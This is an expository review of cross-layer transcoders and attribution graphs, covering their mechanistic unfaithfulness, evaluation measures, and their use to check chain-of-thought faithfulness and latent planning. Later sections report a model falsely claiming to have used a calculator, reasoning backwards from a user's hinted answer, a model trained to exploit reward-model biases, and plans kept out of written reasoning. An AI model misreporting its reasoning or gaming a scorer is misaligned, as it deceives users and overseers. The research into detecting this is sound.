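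They suggest a search that relies less on guesswork: removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active. This would work for the example in the table, but not if the "can't answer" feature had two strong suppressors. If a feature for the name and a feature for a familiar question each contributed −8, removing either one would leave the "can't answer" feature with an input of −3, so it would stay inactive. The search would then miss both suppressors, just as removing one head at a time can miss the backups in an OR gate.

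Looking for connections that hold across many prompts doesn't avoid the problem. The transcoder's fixed weights include many large connections that play no part in what the model does, so Ameisen and colleagues filter them by how often the two features are active together. One of their measures multiplies the fixed weight V from feature i to feature j by

E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over many texts. If feature i always prevents feature j from becoming active, at least one of the two activations is zero on every token. The measure is then zero too, however strongly negative V is, so the filter discards the connection.

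## When the replacement model computes differently from the original

Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of how their 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". In the per-layer graph, a long chain of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph collapses the chain into features in layer 1 and doesn't show this mutual strengthening.

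If the exchange also takes place in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful, because it computes the right values in a different way from the model. Error nodes wouldn't reveal this, because they record only how far the values are off. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the exchange takes place in the original model.

### The right output from the wrong calculation

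A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs on its training data without computing them as the layer does, as Olah argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). Similarly, two programs can sort a list in different ways and return the same result. On unusual inputs, however, the transcoder and the layer may give different results. Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thinks he and others underestimated this risk when they moved from describing activations with SAEs to describing computation with transcoders.

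He illustrates the problem with a tiny model that takes the absolute value of every number in a list:

y = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A transcoder trained on random lists found these two units for each position. Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises and outputs p as a whole, although the model treats p like any other list.

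The transcoder memorised p because the sparsity penalty discourages active features. The model's own method needs three of them on p, one for each 1, whereas the memorised version needs only one. How strongly the transcoder memorised p depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the extra feature outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) in each of the first three positions. On p it outputs 1, 1, 1, which matches the model. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the model outputs 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The transcoder has zero reconstruction error on p but responds wrongly to a small change in x₁.

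The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, and the memorising feature disappeared. He presents this as a preliminary result on a toy problem. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty by adding features that have large weights but are barely active. In a real model, a perfect match might not be desirable, because neurons that represent several things at once blur the Jacobian.

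He also points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far, because it has to match the model after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would probably be the same program. This limit is reassuring for per-layer transcoders, which compute each layer's output from that layer's input. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to diverge, because an early feature can supply a later layer's output before the model has computed that layer's input.

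### A transcoder that skips a step

Georg Lange and colleagues argue that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for using this freedom. They first argued this in a post about a one-week project, and then in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

Their toy model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer compares the two pairs:

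e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b are the same, e and f are both 0. The second pair works the same way, so the sum reaches 2, and i becomes 1, only when the two values in each pair differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four were each active for one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that were the same and cancelled the matching intermediate values. A per-layer transcoder also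 had no error, but its second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the original does.

A graph based on the cross-layer transcoder would show the inputs producing the answer directly. But the original model stops producing the answer when the connection between the two layers is cut. Neither transcoder leaves any error, so the replacement score would be the same for the right graph and the wrong one.

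A reader of the post suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, which could expose the shortcut. The sum of four units of the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), with the signs adjusted for each true case, gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of 1 and −1. But when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original computes e = 2 and outputs 1, while the four units sum to 0.

Lange agreed that such tests would be useful but didn't accept them as a definition of faithfulness. Two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Which view is right depends on the question. A difference that never affects the output can be ignored when predicting the model's output on unusual text, but not when determining whether the model carried out an intermediate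 calculation.

### Why a shortcut is cheap

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used for sparsity increases with

tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and W joins together all the directions the feature writes to later layers. If a feature writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the length of W is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features that write to one layer each have a combined length of 4. The tanh function flattens large values, which makes the extra directions cheaper still. In a TopK transcoder, which only limits how many features are active, they cost nothing.

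Using an early feature that is already active to write a later layer's output therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there. A shallow shortcut usually needs many more units than a calculation in several steps, but the penalty applies only to active features, so a large lookup table adds little to it if only a few entries are active at a time. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be impractical for the computations in real language models, which have far more than 16 possible inputs.

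They looked for signs of the same behaviour in GPT-2 small by training both kinds of transcoder with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly and otherwise similarly, had about the same number in every layer. They also compared graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the positive contributions in the cross-layer graphs, whereas in the per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly over all layers.

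The argument predicts these patterns, but they would also appear if cross-layer transcoders worked as intended, representing a signal once, when it first appears, instead of repeating it in every layer. A Copenhagen feature that persists from layer 1 to layer 10 looks the same as one that bypasses the eight layers of real computation in between.

### Memorised text and a known mechanism

The most detailed example from a real model is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT License, a standard software licence it has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Lange and colleagues read this as general language processing with a small correction for the memorised text. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart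 to the present-tense group. Its features for "sell" connect mostly to very early features for individual tokens, as if the model had looked up the next word.

To check the present-tense features, the researchers had a language model write 20 lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control texts. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the lists and in none of the controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and changed it similarly for an invented licence.

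One reader objected that this might be a single missing feature in a single transcoder. Lange replied that the example was meant to show missing middle-layer features, which the training objective encourages, and that the group was working on more cases. The post also says that the model may use a lookup table here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would have added steps that the model doesn't take. The conference paper's abstract still describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

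A better check is to use a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that when GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, some of its MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for the same model, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes rather different components. The feature with the largest effect on one plausible answer mainly promotes numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature is active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714.

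Both features help with 1711, but neither compares years in general. Part of the difference comes from the method, since Goodfire chose features using one prompt and the earlier study chose neurons using many. In their August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues say that such features are probably narrow because transcoders are trained to be sparse. They describe something similar when models add numbers. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs show a collection of lookup features.

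Olah would treat some of these cases as a problem of simplicity. Many separate features can accurately approximate a smooth curve, and a graph built from them is correct but cumbersome. The graph becomes unfaithful if the features respond differently from the model when something changes.

### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested for differences between the replacement model and the original in two ways. First, in the ablation experiment on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that influence identifies the pairs of features that matter. But a rank correlation measures only order, so the graph could overstate every effect tenfold without lowering the correlation.

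The second test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. The two models match exactly before the change, so any difference afterwards comes from how they respond to it. The test compares Δ, the change in the original's activations at some later layer, with Δ′, the change in the replacement's. The researchers moved the activations along random directions, moved them along directions that features read, or altered an earlier feature. They consider the last kind of change the most realistic.

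One layer later, Δ and Δ′ had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so the replacement model's change points in roughly the same direction as the original's.

The agreement gets much worse over the following layers. The error in direction grows gradually, but the size of the change can be far off, especially with large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation denominators, which in the original model adjust to the size of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries also did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct activations better.

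Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders on direction. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change, but with the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. The difference would probably be clearer if skipped steps made cross-layer transcoders much less faithful in general. But the test averages over many changes, so it could easily miss a skipped step on a particular prompt.

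These results look much worse than those of the interventions in the published case studies, most of which had the expected effects. But the case studies are an easier test, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and use whichever range of layers gives the largest effect. In principle, a graph predicts how any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They found these predictions reasonably good for features a few layers away and much worse for features further on.

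### What an intervention confirms almost automatically

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting C, and C promoting the token X. Suppressing A in the original model should then weaken B and C and make X less likely. Only some of these results are informative.

Setting A to zero is nearly certain to affect B. Suppose B's input is 10 units, and the edge from A supplies 4 of them. That edge was calculated by measuring how much of A's output lies along the direction B reads, with attention frozen. The intervention removes the same output, and the researchers then measure B along the same direction. B's input falls by 4 because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. If the intervention extends to B's own layer, this result is guaranteed, even if the original model doesn't use B.

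The effect on C is a real test because the signal between B and C has to pass through the original model's MLPs, which may not respond to the loss of A as the transcoder's features do. Ameisen and colleagues say that their interventions mainly test these later "knock-on effects".

The distinction affects how much we can conclude from other results. The ablations behind the 0.72 correlation intervened on each feature's own layer and the next two, so the method itself produced some of the agreement between nearby features. In the licence example, the suppressed features directly promote present-tense verbs, so it's not surprising that suppressing them made another verb form more likely. The features were also active on new lists and inactive on the controls, which is better evidence that Gemma represents something of the kind.

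A failed prediction can also be ambiguous. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ablated individual features of cross-layer transcoders and found that most had no effect, with an average of only about 185 features having any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy, so a feature may play the role the graph gives it even though removing it alone changes nothing. Partly for this reason, researchers often set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, but such a strong intervention may take the model outside its normal range.

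### What each measure rewards

A replacement model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. When Lindsey and colleagues compared replacement models for GPT-2 in August 2025, fine-tuning brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered the replacement score. The unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. The predictions may have improved because the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors or to preserve what matters most for the output, neither of which necessarily increases the share of influence that starts at tokens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that giving reconstruction more weight in training might have worked better.

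Whether skip connections help also depends on the measure. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) presented them as a clear improvement, with more interpretable features for the same loss of performance. In GPT-2, they reduced reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score, because the errors they pass on from earlier layers don't count toward that score. In Llama 3.2 1B, the lower reconstruction error outweighed this drawback, giving skip connections a small advantage overall.

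| Measure | It improves when | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | each layer's output is closer to the original | a different way of computing the same output |
| Agreement of predictions | the whole replacement model gives the same answers | any difference in the steps before the answer |
| Replacement score | more influence runs from tokens through features | features that skip or invent steps |
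| Response to changes | both models react alike to the changes tried | differences that other changes would reveal |

Longer paths tend to lower the replacement score, so a graph that skips a real step can score higher than one that includes it. Cross-layer transcoders outperformed per-layer ones on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. That advantage may come partly from removing repetition and partly from removing real steps, and the score doesn't separate the two.

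Most work on cross-layer transcoders in 2026 still relies on the first three measures. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training these transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B using explained variance, replacement score and completeness. They train on reconstruction error as a proxy because optimising the replacement score directly was unstable. Neither objective measures whether the transcoder takes the same steps as the model.

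Checking how well predictions agree doesn't settle the dispute either. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders performed very similarly when they replaced the original MLPs. Both stayed close to the original's performance when they replaced late layers and did worse when they replaced every layer. Two transcoders could perform this similarly and still produce graphs as different as the two for Copenhagen.

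Some studies nevertheless draw conclusions about mechanisms from agreement alone. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for circuits in models of four sizes and, in the smallest, didn't find the kind that extracts facts to remember. Because the replacement model for that size chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, the paper concludes that transcoder quality can't explain the missing circuit. This agreement makes a crude failure of the transcoder unlikely, but the toy transcoder for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) agreed with its model 100% of the time even though it had no second-layer features.

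The latest results suggest that per-layer transcoders aren't a reliable reference either. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, the comparison Olah had recommended. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the original Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP came from features that closely copy a neuron, and its other features agreed less well.

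Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the most active neurons and a trained linear correction. Their predictions were closer to the original model's than those of models built from transcoders, despite much larger reconstruction errors, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on behaviour. The comparison favours neurons because the correction was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, and because the neurons' weights come from that model, so some agreement between the Jacobians is to be expected. Neurons can also match the model's computation and still be hard to interpret, and almost none of them individually represented the specific two-word phrases that transcoder features did.

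### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues use graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test by changing features in the original model. They don't claim that a graph proves a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues defend the method in the same terms. Models often do things that nobody would have guessed, so graphs are a useful source of hypotheses even if some of those hypotheses are wrong.

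Intervening on the original model is a good answer when the hypothesis is that a feature matters and the test measures effects beyond the feature's immediate neighbours. If suppressing Copenhagen features in the original model lowers the probability of "Denmark", those features matter, regardless of how the transcoder learned them.

Intervention experiments are a weaker answer to the objection that graphs skip steps, because they can confirm a graph that shows the wrong route. In the toy model, take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. The cross-layer transcoder has one feature for this case, which writes e = 1, g = 1 and the answer i = 1. Its graph shows the feature causing the answer directly. Suppose a researcher tests this by suppressing the feature's output in the first layer of the original model. The values e and g drop to 0, so the second layer computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 and the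 answer disappears. This matches the graph's prediction, but it happens because of the second-layer step that the graph leaves out.

The researcher would expose the mistake by instead setting only e to 0 before it reaches the second layer. According to the graph, e plays no part in the answer, so i should stay at 1, but in the original model the sum falls from 2 to 1 and i becomes 0. Lange and colleagues recommend this sort of test, which breaks the connection between layers instead of removing a whole feature.

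It is hard to know which connection to break because the cross-layer graph has no node for e, but a per-layer graph of the same prompt can supply candidates. For Copenhagen, researchers could suppress the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model, then check whether the Copenhagen features weaken several layers later, beyond the reach of the automatic effects. If they weaken, the exchange is real and the cross-layer graph omits it. If they don't, the exchange may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, or another path may have compensated.

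Changes to training could also remove some of the incentive. Lange and colleagues propose penalising each layer's output direction separately, so that one feature writing to four layers is penalised as much as four features that each write to one. They hadn't tried this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. This informal result suggests that the form of the penalty isn't the whole explanation. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would rule out the longest jumps and greatly reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip any step within its range.

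## Using circuit graphs to judge a model's written reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Researchers call these steps faithful if they reflect how the model reached its answer (a different sense of the word from the faithfulness of a circuit). They can compare the written steps with a circuit graph for the same answer. But if the text describes a calculation that the graph doesn't show, the model may not have done the calculation, or the graph may have left it out.

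### A calculator the model didn't have

Lindsey and colleagues studied three pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it actually computed the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. In the third, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph shows that the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine.

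The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Checking the number would not have revealed where it came from.

There is good evidence that the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the suggested answer, and the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When they did the same for the square root of 64, the model still got 8, despite some second-guessing. This comparison depends only on what the model wrote, so gaps in the graph can't weaken it. The graph doesn't show why the model used the hint at all, because the method freezes attention.

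In the calculator case, we can tell without a graph that the model didn't use a calculator. The claim that it guessed does depend on the graph, in which Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of a real calculation. They add that they can't rule out computations their method doesn't show. For example, the model might have guessed using the fact that cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to zero. About 29% of random angles have a cosine within 0.1 of 1 or −1, and only about 6% have one within 0.1 of zero. Such a guess would involve some mathematics, though not the calculation described in the model's written reasoning.

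Researchers ran the suppression experiments on the prompt with the hint. They can't run an equivalent test on the calculator prompt because they haven't found a calculation to suppress.

Anthropic's announcement of the research described the method as shedding light on "a part of what happens". That caveat is easy to lose, as when *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary, says the graph showed that the model "had simply guessed".

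### From a missing path to a missing calculation

A missing path is stronger evidence that the model didn't do a calculation if the graph would probably have shown one. As an invented example, suppose we initially think the model is equally likely to have calculated or guessed, and that graphs never show a calculation that didn't happen. If graphs show nine in ten real calculations, finding none lowers the probability that the model calculated from 50% to 9%. If they show only one in four, the probability falls only to 43%.

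Nobody has measured this rate for cosines. The replacement score can't substitute for that measurement, because it gives the share of influence that starts at input tokens and doesn't show what the errors contain. When the score is high, less of the influence comes from errors, where a calculation could be hidden, but even a small influence can determine the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example of this from another model, which had been trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. One of those biases favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The path through the features for these biases is weak compared with several others in the graph, but reversing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". A path of similar strength could lie entirely in the error nodes of another graph.

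The square-root graph is weak evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't calculate the cosine, because it shows that the method can detect some arithmetic in the model's written reasoning. But the square root of 64 is a familiar fact, and a transcoder could have features for it and none for cosines. The best reason to believe that the model didn't calculate the cosine is still that it can't do the calculation.

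### Predicting mistakes from a graph

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find. They suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts, which an automatic classifier could use. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a similar classifier in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, but it predicts whether a written step is correct, not whether it is faithful. These are different properties, because a model can write down its real reasoning and still be wrong, and it can reach a roughly correct cosine by working backwards from a hint.

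The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths word problems. A larger model marked each step right or wrong. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, the researchers kept a mark only if a program agreed with it. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether correct arithmetic on a wrong number should count as correct.

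For each remaining step, they built an attribution graph with per-layer transcoders and reduced it to measurements such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and influence, the density of the connections, and the probability of the most likely next token. The classifier learned to recognise wrong steps from these measurements alone. The scores below give the chance that it rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

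| Problems | Steps that are wrong | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| In words | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its hidden states. The arithmetic result is strong, but wrong steps are rare. To catch 95% of them, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the right steps too, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

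Some of the controls are reassuring. A much simpler classifier did about as well with the same measurements, scoring 0.76, 0.90 and 0.74. The advantage over other methods also held among arithmetic expressions with the same number of operations, so the classifier isn't just picking out long problems. But the classifier learns patterns specific to each task. It scored 0.57 on word problems after training on arithmetic, and 0.46 on Boolean expressions after training on word problems, which is slightly worse than guessing.

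Zhao and colleagues build each graph at the step's last token, which makes it doubtful that the graphs trace the computation behind the step, as the paper presents them. An attribution graph explains the next token, so these graphs explain what the model writes after the step, when any mistake is already part of its input. The classifier may partly detect how the model responds to a wrong statement in the text. With graphs from just before the step, the classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.86 for arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 for Boolean expressions, and hardly changed for word problems. Those graphs can't contain the mistake, so they are better evidence of a difference that comes before it. But they explain only the first token of the step, and the model may go wrong several tokens later.

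### What happened to the errors

The main text of the paper lists only tokens, features and outputs as nodes. It also describes the model as running on the transcoders' outputs, which would leave no errors to record. But an appendix lists the influence of "error" nodes among the classifier's inputs, so the study did keep them. It doesn't state how large that influence is. Zhao and colleagues call these nodes the model's "direct pass-through states", but in the software they used, which Hanna and colleagues wrote, the nodes hold the transcoders' reconstruction errors.

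If the transcoders reconstruct wrong steps less well than right ones, high error influence would help the classifier flag wrong steps, but it would reveal very little about how the model went wrong. When Zhao and colleagues left out one group of measurements at a time, the arithmetic score fell most, to 0.88, without the group that contains error influence. That group also includes feature activations and the layers the features are in, so we can't tell how much error influence contributed. Leaving out the measurements of the graph's shape, such as its density, lowered the score least, to 0.91.

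Zhao and colleagues also corrected two mistakes by changing single features. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Switching off a multiplication feature in the last layer made it add 7 first and reach the right answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected a misread minus sign. These experiments show that the features affect the model's output. But a last-layer feature acts almost directly on that output, so switching off one that promotes multiplying will make multiplying less likely. This doesn't explain why the model multiplied too early. Two successes also aren't enough to show how often such corrections work, and Zhao and colleagues present them as a proof of concept.

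### Comparing the text with the circuit

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a method meant to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. It represents each piece of written reasoning in two ways and measures the distance between the two representations. It uses the same model and transcoders as Zhao and colleagues.

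For each sentence, CIE-Scorer picks a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. It traces a circuit for those tokens and uses a neural network to compress the circuit into a vector, the sentence's internal representation. For the external representation, it averages the model's hidden states over the sentence at layer 15 and adapts the result with a second network. It then links the sentences into two graphs, one for each representation, and calculates how badly the graphs match. It treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

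Shen and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions for which people had labelled the written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The last column is for a language model that judged the text using a detailed scoring guide.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Classifier of Zhao and colleagues | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69% | out of memory | 53% |
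| Common misconceptions | 78% | 68% | 61% |
| Algebra | 77% | 63% | 74% |
| Biomedicine | 78% | out of memory | 70% |

These are good results for the benchmark, but they don't establish that the method detects a mismatch between text and computation. The people who labelled the reasoning looked for visible signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen, and couldn't see what the model had computed. The two networks learned from these labels to make the distance small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means the reasoning resembles other examples that people labelled unfaithful. The "external" representation also comes from the model's own activations, so the method compares two summaries of the model's internal activity.

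It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute. Removing the network that encodes them lowered accuracy, averaged over the four sets, from 75.5% to 65.5%, and so did choosing tokens by uncertainty alone. Neither version shows how well the method would do without any circuits. Shen and colleagues could test this by training a version on the hidden states alone, or by giving each piece of reasoning the circuits from a different question. If accuracy hardly changed, the circuits would be adding little.

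The paper lists tokens, features and outputs as nodes but doesn't mention error nodes, so readers can't tell whether its graphs include them. The method also keeps only the features at the selected tokens as sources. As a result, it traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than the method of Zhao and colleagues, so tracing longer reasoning is more practical. But the paper doesn't report how much of the influence on the output comes from the features the method keeps.

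### Why a graph without errors looks complete

Deleting error nodes and rescaling the remaining inputs makes every graph look fully explained. In the small graph used earlier to calculate the scores, the output L gets 60% of its input from feature B, 20% from feature A and 20% from an error. The prompt token x has an influence of 0.52. Without the errors, L gets 75% of its input from B and 25% from A, B gets all of its input from A, and A gets all of its input from x. The influence of x rises to 1, and so do the replacement and completeness scores.

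If errors instead supply 95% of the input to every node, and A, B and x divide the remaining 5% in the same proportions as before, the replacement score is below 0.001. Deleting the errors and rescaling the remaining inputs makes this graph identical to the first one, so nobody could tell which graph had accounted for about half of the influence and which for almost none.

Deleting the errors without rescaling does less harm, because a reader who knows L's total input can still see that the remaining edges don't add up to it.

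A classifier can work well on either kind of graph. If the surviving features differ reliably between right and wrong steps, it will predict mistakes on new steps, even if those features carry only a small part of the computation. Researchers can check its accuracy without knowing what the graphs leave out. But a researcher who concludes from a graph that the model skipped a step, or that its text misdescribes what it did, is making a claim about the whole computation. Supporting that claim requires that graph's error share and a reason to think the missing step isn't among the errors.

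### Testing for unwritten plans

A model might also plan something without writing the plan down, so anyone who relies on its written reasoning to notice bad intentions could miss them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for such plans in Qwen-3 models and keeps the error nodes in its graphs. It counts an internal representation of a later word as a plan only if the representation causes the model both to produce that word and to write earlier words that prepare for it.

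The second condition excludes many cases that might look like planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". This is planning only if that representation also helps cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model could predict "is" without knowing the capital.

In one test, models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate the word "accountant". The test includes 458 such descriptions, of which 105 require "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

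The graphs contain features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which activate other features that promote "an". Only a small part of the total influence passes through these planning features, so the study also tests their effect directly. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying their activations by five made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Strengthening the same number of random features brought no improvement.

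To test the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature happens to promote "an" directly, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so a good part of the influence does pass through the intermediate features shown in the graph.

Other tests gave less support for planning. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the graphs had few planning features, and changing those features had little effect. When the models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, planning features were more common for small numbers than for larger ones. The paper leaves open whether the models lack features for the larger numbers or the transcoders missed them.

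Rhyming couplets met only the first condition. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from the new second line and the original one, then had the model complete both while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to prepare for that rhyme, the rhyme should have appeared more often after the new line, but it appeared about equally often after both.

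This is better evidence against planning than a missing path would be, because it comes from a change that should have had a visible effect if the model were planning. It isn't conclusive, because the rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, and the change would not have affected a plan held in the features it missed or in an error node.

Another experiment avoids the problem of errors, at least at one token. Earlier work had trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and had treated their success as evidence of planning. The researchers trained similar probes, which worked fairly well on some models. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to that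 animal less than 10% of the time. The replacement included everything a transcoder would have missed at that token, so the experiment couldn't have missed a plan in an error node there, although the model could have stored one at an earlier token.

The study doesn't apply these conditions to unfaithful written reasoning like the cosine example, because Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks that complex.
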